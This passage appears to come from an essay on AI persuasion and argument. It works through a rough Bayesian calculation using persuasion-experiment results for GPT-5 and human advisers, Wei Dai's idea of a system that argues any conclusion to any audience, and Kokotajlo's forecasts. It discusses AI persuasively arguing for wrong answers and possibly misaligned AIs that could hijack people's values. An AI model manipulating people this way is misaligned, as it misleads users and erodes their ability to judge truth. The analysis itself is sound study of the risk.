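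The paper's main conclusion is that such AI would undermine our justification for beliefs we form through argument. Philosophers call this "undercutting defeat". If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. In the same way, if an AI could have made an equally convincing case for the opposite conclusion, your being convinced by its argument is very weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

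The results from Jones and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and you have no other information. If a human adviser convinces you, the chance that the answer is right is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.33), or 66%. If GPT-5 convinces you, the chance is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.63), or 55%. It would be 50% if both kinds of argument worked equally often, as they would for very skilled persuaders under a shared ceiling.

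One objection is that real assistants don't argue for wrong answers half the time. If GPT-5 were right nine times out of ten and persuaded people at the same rates, an answer it convinced you of would have a 92% chance of being right. People already manage with imperfect advisers. A comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares AIs to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. These advisers influence politicians, but the commenter wouldn't call them extremely persuasive. Readers also don't have to trust the source of some arguments, such as a short calculation, because they can check every step.

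This reply shows that we could still learn from AI, but it concedes much of the paper's point about argument. You could already be 90% sure that GPT-5's answer was right before hearing its case, and being convinced adds only 2 percentage points. The belief may be well founded, but it depends almost entirely on the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to that record only when they got feedback. The Cambridge paper also warns that persuasive AI could make motivated reasoning worse, and a record of honest answers wouldn't stop people from asking an AI to defend whatever they wanted to believe.

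### Persuasion on demand

The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a system that takes any conclusion and any audience and produces the arguments for that conclusion that would most convince that audience. He worries that people could then not join a discussion without risking someone hijacking their values. In the model, this resembles a case where truth has no head start and the ceiling is too high to matter.

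Nothing in the experiments comes close to that. People could also defend themselves by ignoring outsiders' arguments and judging speakers by whether they seem friendly. Many may do this already, which would help explain why political arguments so often fail. But this defence works like a very low ceiling on honest and dishonest speakers alike. If nobody outside your group could move you more than 2 points, that would limit the harm liars could do to you, but it would also keep outsiders from correcting your mistakes.

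Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, expects slower and less dramatic change, with persuasion tools and defences both improving. He thinks it's possible but unlikely that truth would win if every side had powerful tools for making arguments, because two decades of widespread internet use and better AI don't seem to have had that effect. If every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might stay the same, but he expects access to be uneven, which would leave fewer and stronger ideologies.

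Two decades may be too short a test, though. A few groups may dominate a new medium at first and lose that dominance as more people learn to use it, as perhaps happened with print and radio. Social media is also a poor guide to what chatbots will do, because a feed that selects posts for attention works very differently from an assistant that answers a direct question.

Kokotajlo thinks some fields reward being right, including science, the stock market and sports betting, while religion and politics don't seem to. One likely reason is feedback. A gambler who falls for a bad argument loses money, but a voter who falls for one may never find out. Kokotajlo also thinks people might be able to give truth an advantage in some fields by setting the rules of debate. The instruction that made GPT-4o argue accurately is a small example.
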